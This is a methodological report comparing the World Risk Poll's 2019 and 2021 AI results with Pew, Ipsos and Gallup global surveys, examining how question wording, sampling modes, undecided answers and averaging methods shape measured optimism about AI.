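# The World Risk Poll's AI results compared with Pew, Ipsos and other global surveys

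## The surveys and their main findings

The World Risk Poll has the widest reach so far of the international surveys of public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI). The polling company Gallup carries out this survey of risk and safety for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a London charity. In 2019 and 2021, Gallup asked people in more than 100 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Since then, Pew Research Center in Washington, the market research company Ipsos, and Gallup itself in a newer project have asked people in 25 to 37 countries other questions about AI. People appear mildly hopeful about AI in some surveys and clearly worried in others. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between countries and years, and some comes from how the surveys work.

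### The World Risk Poll

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, began the World Risk Poll in 2019 to fill gaps in the world's data on risk and repeats it every two years, according to its *About the Poll*. Most of the questions concern ordinary dangers such as unsafe food and water, traffic accidents, violent crime and severe weather, with AI as a side topic.

Gallup asks the World Risk Poll's questions during interviews for the Gallup World Poll, a survey it has run since 2005 that now reaches people aged 15 and over in at least about 140 countries each year. These questions are limited to about ten minutes, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). The World Risk Poll therefore uses the World Poll's samples, translations and field staff, and researchers can link a person's answer on AI to their other answers to Gallup.

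With some exceptions, the World Poll uses probability samples, which Gallup draws at random so that each member of the population has a known chance of selection. For a face-to-face survey, Gallup picks small areas at random. Interviewers then follow a fixed walking rule to choose households, and a computer usually picks one person from the list of those living there. People cannot volunteer to take part. The standard calculation of sampling error assumes random selection. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, about the size of a typical World Poll survey in one country, a result near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way. Gallup's face-to-face samples cluster people by neighbourhood, which usually widens the margin somewhat.

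Gallup has completed four waves of the Poll, with 154,195 interviews in 2019, 125,911 in 2021, 146,910 in 2023 and 143,459 in 2025. The "World Risk Poll 2026" series uses the 2025 interviews, and the AI results that the Foundation published in 2022 come from the 2021 interviews.

Those AI results cover 121 countries and territories. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) found that 39% of people worldwide thought AI would "mostly help" and 28% thought it would "mostly harm". About three in ten had no opinion or did not know. Net optimism, the percentage giving the favourable answer minus the percentage giving the unfavourable one, was a modest +11.

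Optimism about AI varied by group. Among men, 42% expected AI mostly to help, compared with 35% of women. The gap was wider between people with internet access (44%) and people without it (28%). Of those who called religion important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI mostly to help, compared with 48% of the rest. Schooling does not explain the religious gap, because the Foundation found a similar one among people who had both internet access and post-secondary education. In the same interview, Gallup also asked about self-driving cars, as a specific use of AI. Only 27% said they would feel safe riding in one, and 65% said they would not.

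Worldwide opinion of AI barely changed between the World Risk Poll's 2019 and 2021 waves. Among the countries that took part in both, "mostly help" went from 40% to 39% and "mostly harm" from 30% to 28%, so net optimism went from +10 to +11. Internet users were more optimistic than other people, and internet use rose from 54% to 63% of people in the countries that Gallup surveyed both times. By a rough calculation, that rise would add only about 1.4 points to "mostly help" if each group kept its 2021 level of optimism, and other changes could easily mask such a small effect. Individual countries may have changed more than the world figure, since a rise in one can cancel a fall in another.

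Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists no further questions about AI in the 2023 or 2025 waves. The 2023 wave included questions on workplace safety and household waste, and the 2025 wave included questions on climate change and disaster warnings. In both waves, Gallup asks people to name, in their own words, the greatest risk to their safety in daily life, and files some of the answers under "Internet/technology related risks". This category is the closest either wave comes to covering AI. It could include fears of AI, but also fears of online fraud, and it doesn't record people's hopes about AI because it only covers risks.

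The World Risk Poll has no data on opinion about AI from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In its report on the 2021 wave, the Foundation wrote that many people encountered AI mainly through assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The 39% and 28% figures are a good record of what people thought then, but weak evidence about opinion in 2026. Views could have changed most among the large group who had no opinion.

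### Surveys since ChatGPT

Pew Research Center is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its primary funder. In spring 2025, the Center asked people in 25 countries about AI as part of its yearly Global Attitudes Survey. It published the results that October in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). The main question was whether the growing presence of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

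Pew Research Center summarises its results with a country median, the middle value when countries are ranked, with each country counted equally regardless of population. A median of 42% were equally concerned and excited, 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. Subtracting 34 from 16 gives a rough net optimism of −18, which is not exact because the median country for concern may differ from the median country for excitement. Most people had heard or read something about AI, with medians of 34% for a lot, 47% for a little and 14% for nothing at all.

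On 17 September 2026, Pew published a newer and larger round covering 37 countries, which Lippert (2026) and three colleagues at the Center reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives the new medians as 37% more concerned than excited and 41% equally concerned and excited. The mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned in only one country. The rise from 34% to 37% does not by itself show a trend, because adding twelve countries can shift a median even if nobody changes their mind. Lippert does report growing concern in some places, which is better evidence of change. Answers about jobs were more lopsided, with a median of 46% expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 9% expecting more, and a quarter not sure.

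Five days after Pew's release, Gallup published contrasting results in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). Optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in the West. Positive feelings led negative ones in 34 of the 37 (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). Gallup calls the exceptional mood in rich countries, where many people use AI daily and still fear for the future, the "Paradox of the Worried West", a phrase Gault repeated in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026).

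Gallup and Pew can agree closely about a country when they ask similar questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of the United States, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. Pew's and Gallup's surveys both offered a middle answer, and in each only 9% of respondents chose the positive one. When Gallup's results are more positive than Pew's, it therefore makes sense to look at the questions and the choice of countries before attributing the difference to Gallup's methods.

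The results from the 37 countries are the first from a much larger project. Gallup added a set of AI questions to its 2026 World Poll in partnership with Microsoft, and planned to ask them in more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho justified the work in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* by saying that no standardised global data on the subject existed yet, although Gallup's own fieldwork for the World Risk Poll had produced comparable answers from 121 countries in 2021. Those answers were to one general question, and were collected before chatbots became common. The new questions cover awareness, use and feelings, but do not repeat the help-or-harm question. The new data will fill the gap in time that the Poll left, but the two sets of results cannot be joined into a single trend line.

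In Gallup's new figures, an average of 57% of respondents across the 37 countries had never used AI, according to *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE carried by ABC Color. Gallup doesn't ask people who have not heard of AI about their use of it or attitudes to it. It tested beforehand whether people who had heard of AI but not used it could give considered answers, and many could. But the test consisted of 48 interviews in four countries, and Lau and Nugroho wanted to see how well non-users understood the questions in the field before drawing firm conclusions.

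Ipsos has the longest-running annual AI survey of these organisations. Its AI Monitor, now in its fifth edition, covered 32 countries in 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often feel both. ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, puts the nervous share at 50%, down from 53% a year earlier.

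That small fall in nervousness does not mean that people have warmed to AI. Ipsos also asks whether AI products and services bring more benefits than drawbacks, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics, shows agreement with a similar statement rising from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The trend mostly reversed in 2026. Ipsos (2026) found that people had become less likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both years. At the same time, 66% of respondents expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years.

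Ipsos runs the Monitor on Global Advisor, its online platform, and relies largely on opt-in online panels, which are pools of internet users who have signed up to take surveys. The company picks respondents to fill quotas, for instance so many women under 35, until the sample resembles the population on those traits. The method is cheap and quick, but it misses people who are never online, even when quotas balance the sample by age or sex. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people without internet access were much less hopeful about AI. If that pattern still holds, an online sample in a country with low internet use should lean optimistic.

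Other surveys add breadth but ask about different things. KPMG, the accounting firm, and the University of Melbourne have studied trust in AI across 47 countries. Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries for Google between 22 September and 10 October 2025. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Google and Microsoft both sell AI products, which is relevant to surveys that carry their names, but sponsorship alone is not evidence that the answers are wrong.

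The table sets out the surveys that the comparison draws on most. Where a sponsor publishes medians, the headline result gives medians.

| Survey | Sponsor | Fieldwork | Countries | Sample | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, first wave | Lloyd's Register Foundation | 2019 | More than 100 | 154,195 | 40% mostly help, 30% mostly harm, in countries that took part in both waves |
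| World Risk Poll, second wave | Lloyd's Register Foundation | 2021 | 121 | 125,911 | 39% mostly help, 28% mostly harm |
| Global Attitudes Survey 2025 | Pew Research Center | Spring 2025 | 25 | National samples of adults | 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |
| Pew's 2026 round | Pew Research Center | 2026 | 37 | National samples of adults | 37% more concerned, 41% equally both |
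| AI Monitor 2026 | Ipsos | 2026 | 32 | National online samples | Excitement and nervousness nearly equal |
| Gallup World Poll AI questions, first results | Gallup and Microsoft | 2026 | 37 of more than 140 planned | At least 1,000 people in a typical country | Positive feelings ahead of negative in 34 countries |

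## How the questions differ

In the 2021 World Risk Poll, hopeful answers about AI outnumbered worried ones by 11 percentage points, while in Pew's spring 2025 survey, worried answers led by about 18. For the Poll, Gallup's interviewers asked people to predict AI's effect on their country, but Pew asked how AI in daily life makes them feel. Someone who expects AI to make the country richer but dreads dealing with machines all day would count as hopeful in the Poll and concerned in Pew's survey.

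| Survey | Description of AI | What people judge | Time span | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll 2019 | Machines or robots that can think and make decisions | Effect on people in the country | Next 20 years | Mostly help, mostly harm, no opinion |
| World Risk Poll 2021 | The same, with "on their own" added | Effect on people in the country | Next 20 years | Mostly help, mostly harm, no opinion |
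| Global Attitudes Survey 2025 | A technology that learns human tasks, such as recognising speech | Own feelings about growing use in daily life | Present | More excited, more concerned, equally both |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | Products and services using AI | Own feelings; whether benefits exceed drawbacks | Mostly the present | Agree or disagree with each statement |
| Gallup World Poll 2026 | Common uses, with named tools | Own feelings | Mostly the present | Yes or no to each emotion |

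### Definition, subject and time span

In the 2021 World Risk Poll, interviewers began by telling people that there are now "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", and that this is usually called artificial intelligence. Pew Research Center's questionnaire describes AI much more modestly, as learning tasks that people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. This description appears in a question about how much respondents know about AI, just before the question about concern and excitement.

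The Poll's description of AI as robots that make their own decisions probably sounds more alarming than Pew's mention of speech recognition. If so, the definitions should have made the Poll's answers more negative than Pew's, but they were more positive. The gap between the two surveys might have been larger if both had used the same definition.

There is little direct evidence on this. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a research review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes one relevant test. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans which applications used "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and the choice of term made little difference to the answers. But people could name the same applications under either term and still fear robots more. The review also covers a British survey from 2019 or earlier in which a quarter of respondents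 thought AI simply meant robots. The Poll's mention of robots would have changed little for people who held that view.

The Poll's question is about "people in this country", while Pew's is about the respondent's own feelings. National forecasts and personal worries can differ widely. In a May 2023 YouGov poll of the UK, which Dreksler and colleagues also cite, 64% expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% were very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their own job. Forecasts are therefore not always more optimistic than personal feelings.

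The 20-year horizon could also affect answers, though it isn't clear in which direction. People who expect trouble first and benefits later could answer optimistically. In the World Economic Forum's 2023–24 survey of people in business, government and civil society, however, harm from AI ranked low among global risks over two years but sixth over ten.

### Help, harm or no opinion

In 2021, 39% of people worldwide chose "mostly help", 28% chose "mostly harm", 2% answered "neither", 22% had no opinion, and 8% did not know or refused to answer. Only two thirds of respondents chose a side, and 58% of those chose "mostly help" (39/(39 + 28)).

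Differences in the size of the undecided group can distort comparisons between countries. In Germany, 59% said "mostly help", compared with 48% in Iceland, but 36% of Icelanders had no opinion or did not know, compared with 11% of Germans. Among people who took a side, about 75% in Germany and 77% in Iceland said "mostly help".

Internet users were more hopeful than others even when undecided people are left out. In the results from Lloyd's Register Foundation, similar shares of people with and without internet access had no opinion (22% and 23%), but 15% of those without access did not know or refused to answer, compared with 5% of those with access. Among people who gave an opinion, "help" was the majority answer for those with access (63%) but not for those without (47%).

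Interviewers could record "neither" but not "both", so people with mixed feelings had no good answer. In 2019, interviewers could record "both" for a different question, which asked whether the word "risk" suggests opportunity or danger. Some people with mixed feelings presumably picked the side they leaned towards, and others may be among the 22% with no opinion.

The number of people who say they have no opinion also depends on whether the interviewer suggests that answer. Lloyd's Register Foundation has published two versions of the 2021 question that differ on this point. In the appendix to its 2022 report, the question ends by telling all respondents to say so if they have no opinion. In its later list of questions, that sentence appears only in a note for interviewers to use when a respondent asks what the description of AI means.

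The appendix looks closer to what interviewers read out. It includes instructions for the programmer and puts "neither", "don't know" and "refused" in brackets, which usually means interviewers should not read those answers aloud. "Don't have opinion" is not in brackets. If everyone did hear the invitation to say they had no opinion, some of the 22% could have picked a side without it. Pew did not similarly encourage its respondents to opt out.

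The question also changed between waves. In 2019, AI was the last item in a list of three, after genetically modified food and nuclear power. The description of AI lacked the words "on their own", and the wording did not invite people to give no opinion. In 2021, the AI question stood alone, straight after one about riding in a driverless car, which most people said they would not feel safe doing. The near-identical world results for 2019 and 2021 therefore come from slightly different questions.

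In North America, Dreksler and colleagues report, "help" fell from 41% to 33% and "harm" from 47% to 34% between 2019 and 2021. Both fell because the share who took no side rose from 12% to 33%. Among those who chose a side, the balance hardly moved, with "help" at 47% in 2019 and 49% in 2021. A new invitation to say "no opinion" would have that effect, although the share taking no side rose by only about three points worldwide. In Northern and Western Europe, "help" rose from 49% to 64% of those who chose a side, and more undecided people would not by themselves produce such a shift.

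### Pew's middle answer

The Poll had no equivalent of Pew's most common answer, "equally concerned and excited", which a median of 42% chose across 25 countries. A median of 3% gave no answer to Pew's question, while 30% of respondents worldwide in the Poll had no opinion or did not know.

The two surveys' results still differ when the middle group is left out. By Pew's medians, about 32% of those who chose a side were more excited (16/(16 + 34)). If Pew removed the middle answer, roughly nine in ten of the "equally" group would have to choose excitement for its result to match the Poll's 58%.

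Nobody seems to have directly tested which side people who choose a middle answer would take if they had to pick one. But the GovAI review contains pairs of surveys, one with a middle answer and one without, and subtracting one result from the other gives a rough idea.

| Place and year | No middle answer | With a middle answer | Middle group choosing the favourable side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | 38% more benefits, 48% more risks | 14% more benefits, 28% more risks, 43% equal | About 55% |
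| US, 2023 | 34% more benefits, 49% more risks | 9% more good, 41% more harm, 46% equal | About 76% |
| North America and US, 2019 | 41% help, 47% harm | 21% mostly good, 17% mostly bad, 53% equal or "it depends" | About 40% |

These estimates are crude because they compare different surveys with different wording, and the last pair compares the Poll's figures for North America with an American survey. Applying them to Pew's medians would raise the excited share from 32% to between 36% and 52%. The middle answer could therefore explain a good part of the gap with the Poll, but probably not all of it.

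Pew's results have another weakness in countries where many people have not heard of AI. In the published questionnaire, people who have heard nothing about AI are still asked how they feel about it. In Kenya, 49% had heard or read nothing about AI, yet only 10% gave no answer when Pew asked about their feelings. So at least 39% of Kenyan adults reported a feeling about something they had just learned of from the interviewer, as did at least 38% of Indonesian adults. Those answers may be sincere reactions to Pew's description, but they are hardly settled opinions.

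### Agreeing with statements

Ipsos avoids the forced choice in another way. It asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous and, separately, whether they agree that such products make them excited. Many respondents agree with both statements.

Some of that overlap may come from agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with any statement out of politeness, haste or lack of a firm view. If 10% of people in a country agreed with everything and the rest split evenly, each statement would get 55% agreement instead of 50%. This bias raises both excitement and nervousness, so it has little effect on the difference between them. It has more effect on the statement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, which has no opposite statement to offset it. If people in some countries agree more readily than in others, those countries will look more favourable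 to AI than they are.

The size of the bias in each country is unknown. Ipsos could measure it by giving a random half of each sample the reverse statement, that AI has more drawbacks than benefits. Dreksler and colleagues found in January 2025 that researchers had not systematically checked whether the single questions commonly used to measure general attitudes to AI are valid and reliable.

The review offers a hint that the question format matters a great deal. In 2023, 65% of people in Great Britain and 63% in the United States told Ipsos they agreed that AI products and services made them nervous. That October, a British government survey in the two countries asked people which emotions described their feelings about AI, and between 23% and 29% chose "nervous". Agreement bias is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that people who are only mildly nervous may name a different emotion,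 such as hope or excitement, when they can choose among several.

Much of the overlap in Ipsos's results probably reflects real mixed feelings. Pew did not ask respondents to agree or disagree with statements, and the largest group still chose "equally concerned and excited".

### What Gallup's test interviews found

Gallup ran into the same problems when it tested its new AI questions in 48 cognitive interviews, in which researchers ask people how they understood a question and arrived at an answer. The interviews took place in November and December 2025 in the United Kingdom, India, Colombia and South Africa.

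According to Lau and Nugroho, most participants took AI to mean chatbots. They often left out search tools, smart home devices and business software, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition, which described AI as letting computers do things that usually take human thought, confused people more than it helped. Gallup replaced it with common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and named tools familiar in each country.

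Gallup also tested a question on whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. It drew more thoughtful responses than other general questions, but participants resisted choosing between the two. One Indian participant described themselves as "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Others separated their own prospects from other people's, or AI today from AI in the future. A British participant had few personal worries but was concerned about jobs, especially for people starting their careers. Gallup therefore switched to separate yes-or-no questions about feeling happy, sad, worried and so on.

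The Poll's older question has both features that caused problems in these interviews: an abstract definition and a choice between two sides. It does better on the other complaints, because it specifies whose future is at stake ("people in this country") and when (the next 20 years). Forty-eight interviews are enough to show that a question confuses people, but not how often or in which direction it biases the results. The interviews also took place three years after ChatGPT appeared. In 2021, people had no popular chatbot in mind when an interviewer mentioned thinking machines. If Gallup repeated the Poll's question word for word today, many people would be judging chatbots instead.

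Gallup's new format has its own drawbacks. People inclined to agree with statements may also be inclined to say yes, so agreement bias can affect the emotion questions too. Gallup's filter, which the Poll did not have, means that people who have not heard of AI don't have to invent an opinion, but it also leaves them out of the results. Pew found that in many countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, for instance, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. If people who have never heard of AI would be even less enthusiastic, Gallup's filter makes its results more positive than they would be for the whole population.

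### How far wording can move a result

In a proper experiment, a random half of one sample would answer the Poll's question and the other half would answer Pew's. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no study that had systematically compared answers to the various general questions about AI.

The best substitute is to compare surveys of the same population at the same time. In May 2023, YouGov asked people in the UK about the overall impact of AI, and 19% were optimistic, 35% pessimistic and 34% neither, which puts net optimism at −16 points. In the same month, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). There, 41% gave a score above the midpoint and 27% a score below it, which puts net optimism at +14 points.

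That 30-point difference is about as large as the one between the Poll and Pew, and it arose within one country in one month. Words such as "pessimistic" may draw out worries that a plain number does not. But the two surveys also had different samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

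## How people are interviewed and which countries are covered

The samples behind the global surveys differ far more than those of the two British polls of May 2023, which covered the same country in the same month. For the World Risk Poll in 2021, Gallup's interviewers went door to door in Mali. In India in 2026, Ipsos interviewed only well-off internet users.

### How Gallup finds its respondents

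For a face-to-face survey, Gallup divides a country by region or population size and then selects 100 to 125 small areas, or clusters. Where it has good census figures, each area's chance of selection is proportional to its population. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2022) describes the remaining steps in its methods report for the 2021 wave. A supervisor chooses a starting address in each cluster. The interviewer stands with their back to the entrance, turns right and goes to the third household. They try it up to three times unless someone refuses outright. If that fails, they use the same rule to find a replacement household. The interviewer then lists everyone aged 15 or over who lives there, and a computer usually picks one at random.

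Once the interviewer reaches the door, someone who lives alone is certain to be picked, while someone in a home with five adults has a one-in-five chance. Gallup corrects for this by giving more weight to people from larger households. It then adjusts the sample to match census figures for sex, age and, where it has reliable data, education or social status.

Interviewing people in clusters reduces travel but also reduces precision, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. The Foundation's formula for the loss is 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of interviews per cluster and ρ measures how alike people in a cluster are. With ten interviews per cluster and a ρ of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times that of a simple random sample, and the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide. The Foundation's published margins for each country don't include this loss. If they did, Kenya's margin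 would rise from 3.7 points to about 5. Net optimism is even less precise because it is the difference between two uncertain percentages. Its margin in a country like Kenya would be around 8 points.

For telephone surveys, Gallup usually samples both landline and mobile numbers. On a landline, the interviewer asks for the person with the next birthday or picks someone at random from a list of household members. A mobile normally belongs to one person, so the interviewer usually only checks their age. In China in 2021, interviewers instead asked for the oldest man or the youngest woman, to offset telephone samples' tendency to skew by age and sex.

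Gallup draws probability samples, but not everyone it selects agrees to be interviewed. In 2021, the median response rate was 86% in the two countries of Southern Africa, where all interviews were face to face, and 4% in Northern and Western Europe, where all were by telephone. A low response rate biases the AI results only if people who refuse have different views on AI from those who take part, and nobody knows whether they do.

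In 2021, Gallup left out areas with 23% of Mali's population and 20% of Cameroon's for safety or access reasons. If people in those areas are poorer and less often online than the rest of the population, even the Poll slightly overrepresents internet users.

### The pandemic and the move to the web

Gallup normally interviews people face to face in about three quarters of countries. In 2021, when many places still had Covid-19 restrictions, it did so in only 52 of the Poll's 121 countries and territories and used the telephone in the other 69. Of the 119 countries and territories in both the 2019 and 2021 waves, 36 switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews.

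The switch to telephone interviews makes the Poll's only trend on AI harder to interpret. Telephone surveys miss people without phones, and Lloyd's Register Foundation acknowledges that some groups became much harder to reach in those 36 places. It expects its sampling and weighting to correct most of the problem, but gives no estimate of the effect on answers. The switch cannot explain the largest change described earlier, the jump in North Americans who took no side, because Gallup routinely interviews people there by telephone. The new question wording is a more likely cause.

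Face-to-face interviewing had recovered by 2025, when Gallup used it in 93 countries and territories and the telephone in 46. The only exception was China, where Gallup used a web survey, as it had in 2023, of people from commercial opt-in panels, with quotas for age, sex, region and education.

Gallup weighted its Chinese web sample to make it more like a random one, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. It compared the sample with its earlier surveys of China, used a statistical model to estimate how likely each kind of person was to be in the panel, and built the weights from those estimates. This can correct for traits measured in both the web survey and the earlier ones, but not for an unmeasured trait that leads people to join online panels, such as a fondness for new technology.

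Gallup also looked for web respondents who chose "don't know" too often, and removed some of them. In 2021, 28% of people in China had no opinion on AI or did not know. If Gallup asked the Poll's AI question again online with the same screening, the undecided group might shrink even if opinions had not changed.

| Survey | Countries face to face | Countries by telephone | Countries on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
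| World Risk Poll 2021 | 52 | 69 | 0 |
| World Risk Poll 2025 (no AI question) | 93 | 46 | 1 |
| Pew, spring 2025 | 10 | 13 | 2 |
| Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

### Pew's interviews and Ipsos's panels

Pew's methods are similar to the Poll's. In 2025, its contractors interviewed people by telephone in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries. They worked face to face in three Latin American countries (Mexico, Brazil and Argentina), three African ones (Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa), and Turkey, Israel, Indonesia and India. According to Pew Research Center, Gallup itself was one of the three firms that directed the fieldwork outside the United States. That makes it hard to attribute the gap between the Poll and Pew to interviewing quality.

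Pew surveyed people mainly online in two countries, Australia and the United States, and neither sample is opt-in. Pew recruits its American panel by post from a random sample of addresses, and invites the adult in each household with the next birthday. Of the 5,023 Americans who answered the AI questions in June 2025, 181 did so by telephone and the rest online. The response rate was 88% among panel members, but 3% when Pew also counts people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out.

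Ipsos interviewed 23,532 people on its online platform between 20 March and 3 April 2026, with about 1,000 people in each of 15 countries and 500 in each of the other 17. Most of its samples exclude people over 74. Pew found older adults more concerned about AI than younger ones in 18 of 25 countries, so the age limit may make Ipsos's results slightly more favourable.

According to Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the samples in 17 of the 32 countries can be considered representative of adults under 75. In the other 15, respondents are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population. These are Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru in Latin America; China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in South and East Asia; and Ireland, Israel, South Africa and Turkey. Ipsos advises readers to treat results from these 15 countries as the views of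 the more "connected" part of the population.

India is the extreme case. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 people there, all from class A, the top class in a scheme that Indian market researchers use to rank households. Suresh Ramalingam, the head of Ipsos India, described the results as the views of a higher socio-economic class, with a more urban slant. His caveat appears near the end of Ipsos' *On World Environment Day, 71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental* (2026), whose headline refers to Indians in general.

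Ipsos sometimes samples India differently. A technical note for one of its surveys, carried by the trade publication Agency Reporter, describes an Indian sample of about 2,200 people, of whom about 1,800 were interviewed face to face. A change in how people are sampled or interviewed can look like a change in opinion. In the AI Monitor, the share of Indian respondents who said they had a good understanding of AI rose from 67% in 2025 to 82% in 2026. The share rose by no more than 8 points in any other country. Ipsos gives no reason for the jump, but leaves India out of its chart of how excitement changed between the two years.

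### What interviewers and panels do to answers

An interviewer's presence can change answers, because some people say what they expect a stranger to approve of. With AI it isn't obvious what that would be, since enthusiasm can seem modern and worry can seem sensible. On a screen, "don't know" is easier to choose if the option is visible. None of the three organisations gives a figure for these effects on AI questions in its account of its methods, but a few comparisons help.

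In Pew's survey, about half of adults in Australia and the United States were mainly concerned about AI, among the highest shares of any country surveyed. These were also the only two countries where almost nobody spoke to an interviewer, which may have made people more willing to admit worry. Most of their concern is probably real, though, because Australians and Americans were among the four most nervous publics in Ipsos's polling, which is done online in every country. A few percentage points could still come from the way Pew interviewed them.

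China's results deserve more suspicion. In 2021, Gallup dropped a question there about whether people felt safer than five years earlier, because it had become too sensitive to ask. Chinese respondents may also have been wary of telling a caller that a technology their government promotes would do harm, though no one has measured whether this affected answers to the AI question.

The main worry with opt-in panels is who joins. In Ipsos's 2026 results, an average of 46% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks in the 17 countries with representative samples, compared with 67% in the 15 with "connected" samples. The 21-point gap can't all be attributed to panel error, because people in the second group of countries may really be keener on AI. South Korea scored 67% with a representative sample, while Ireland scored 47% with a connected one. But Ipsos also found that people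 with higher incomes were the most positive about AI and the least nervous, so a sample with too many of them will tend to exaggerate a country's enthusiasm.

### Poor countries and people without internet

The 2021 Poll covered eight countries that the World Bank then classed as low-income, among them Afghanistan, Mali and Uganda. Pew's 2025 survey and Ipsos's 2026 survey covered none.

Adding a few low-income countries would not change a world average much, because only a small share of the world's people live in them. Pew's and Ipsos's thin coverage of lower-middle-income countries is more serious. The Poll covered 36 of these countries, Pew covered three (India, Kenya and Nigeria), and Ipsos covered only India, where it interviewed affluent people. The 2026 World Poll that Lau and Nugroho describe should fill much of this gap once Gallup publishes the full results.

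An online survey in 2021 would have missed most people in low-income and lower-middle-income economies. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, only 22% of people in low-income economies had been online in the previous 30 days, compared with 41% in lower-middle-income economies and 76% in upper-middle-income ones. Many more people are online now, but the 2021 figures are the right ones for judging that year's answers on AI.

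In the 2021 Poll, 44% of people with internet access said AI would "mostly help" and 26% said "mostly harm", a net optimism of +18. Among people without access, the split was 28% to 32%, or −4. Net optimism across all respondents was +11, so it would have been 7 points higher if Gallup had interviewed only people with internet access.

The 7 points cannot be used to correct a single country's results, because the split is global and mixes differences between countries with differences within them. For example, if people in China were hopeful about AI whether or not they were online, they would still raise the average for people with access, since most of them are online. That would make the internet look like a cause of optimism.

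Schooling does not account for the whole difference. Among people with primary education or less, 34% expected AI mostly to help, compared with 43% of those in this group who had internet access. That comparison also pools all countries. Pew's survey offers better evidence from within countries. It found that people who use the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, though this compares heavy users with everyone else rather than people online with people offline. Where nearly everyone is online, as in Sweden or South Korea, people without access are too few to affect the results much.

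### Three ways of averaging

Each organisation combines its country results differently. For its world figures, the Poll weights each country by its population aged 15 and over. Pew reports the median across countries. Ipsos reports the simple average of the country percentages and warns that it is not meant to suggest a world total.

The choice can matter a great deal. Take five invented countries, one very large and four small:

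| Country | Population | Hopeful about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 800 million | 60% |
| B | 50 million | 50% |
| C | 50 million | 30% |
| D | 50 million | 25% |
| E | 50 million | 20% |

The population-weighted average is 54%, because four in five people live in country A. The simple average is 37%, and the median is 30%. It would be accurate to report either that most people are hopeful or that fewer than a third are hopeful in the median country.

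The same thing happens with real data, on a smaller scale. In 2026, Ipsos's simple averages were 51% excited and 50% nervous. The medians of the same 32 countries are 47% excited and just under 50% nervous, which puts nervousness slightly ahead. Weighting by population would instead favor excitement, and by much more, because China and India hold more than half the people in Ipsos's countries and about 80% of respondents in both were excited.

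China dominates the Poll's world figure too, accounting for about 9 of the 11 points of net optimism in 2021. It has roughly a fifth of the people aged 15 and over whom the Poll represents, and its own net optimism that year was +43.

Lloyd's Register Foundation has published results that confirm this, although their purpose was to compare people who had experienced discrimination with people who had not. The Foundation left China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates out of the comparison because Gallup could not ask about discrimination there. In the remaining countries, opinion about AI in 2021 was evenly divided. Among people who had experienced discrimination, 35% answered "help" and 35% "harm". Among those who had not, 33% answered "help" and 32% "harm".

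Any error in the Chinese sample also affects the world figure. If Gallup's telephone interviews overstated China's net optimism by 10 points, they overstated the world's by about 2.

The gap between the Poll and Pew is also partly due to China, which Pew did not survey in 2025. Excluding China from the Poll's results narrows the 29-point gap in net optimism by about 10 points.

The rest of Pew's country list does not help explain its gloomier result. Ten of its 25 countries are in Europe, and each counts as much as India in the median. In the 2021 Poll, more people expected help than harm in all three European regions, while more expected harm in all four African regions. Going by those answers, Pew's list, which has only three African countries, should have made its result more hopeful. The cause of the negative result must therefore be something else, such as the question wording or the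 years between the surveys.

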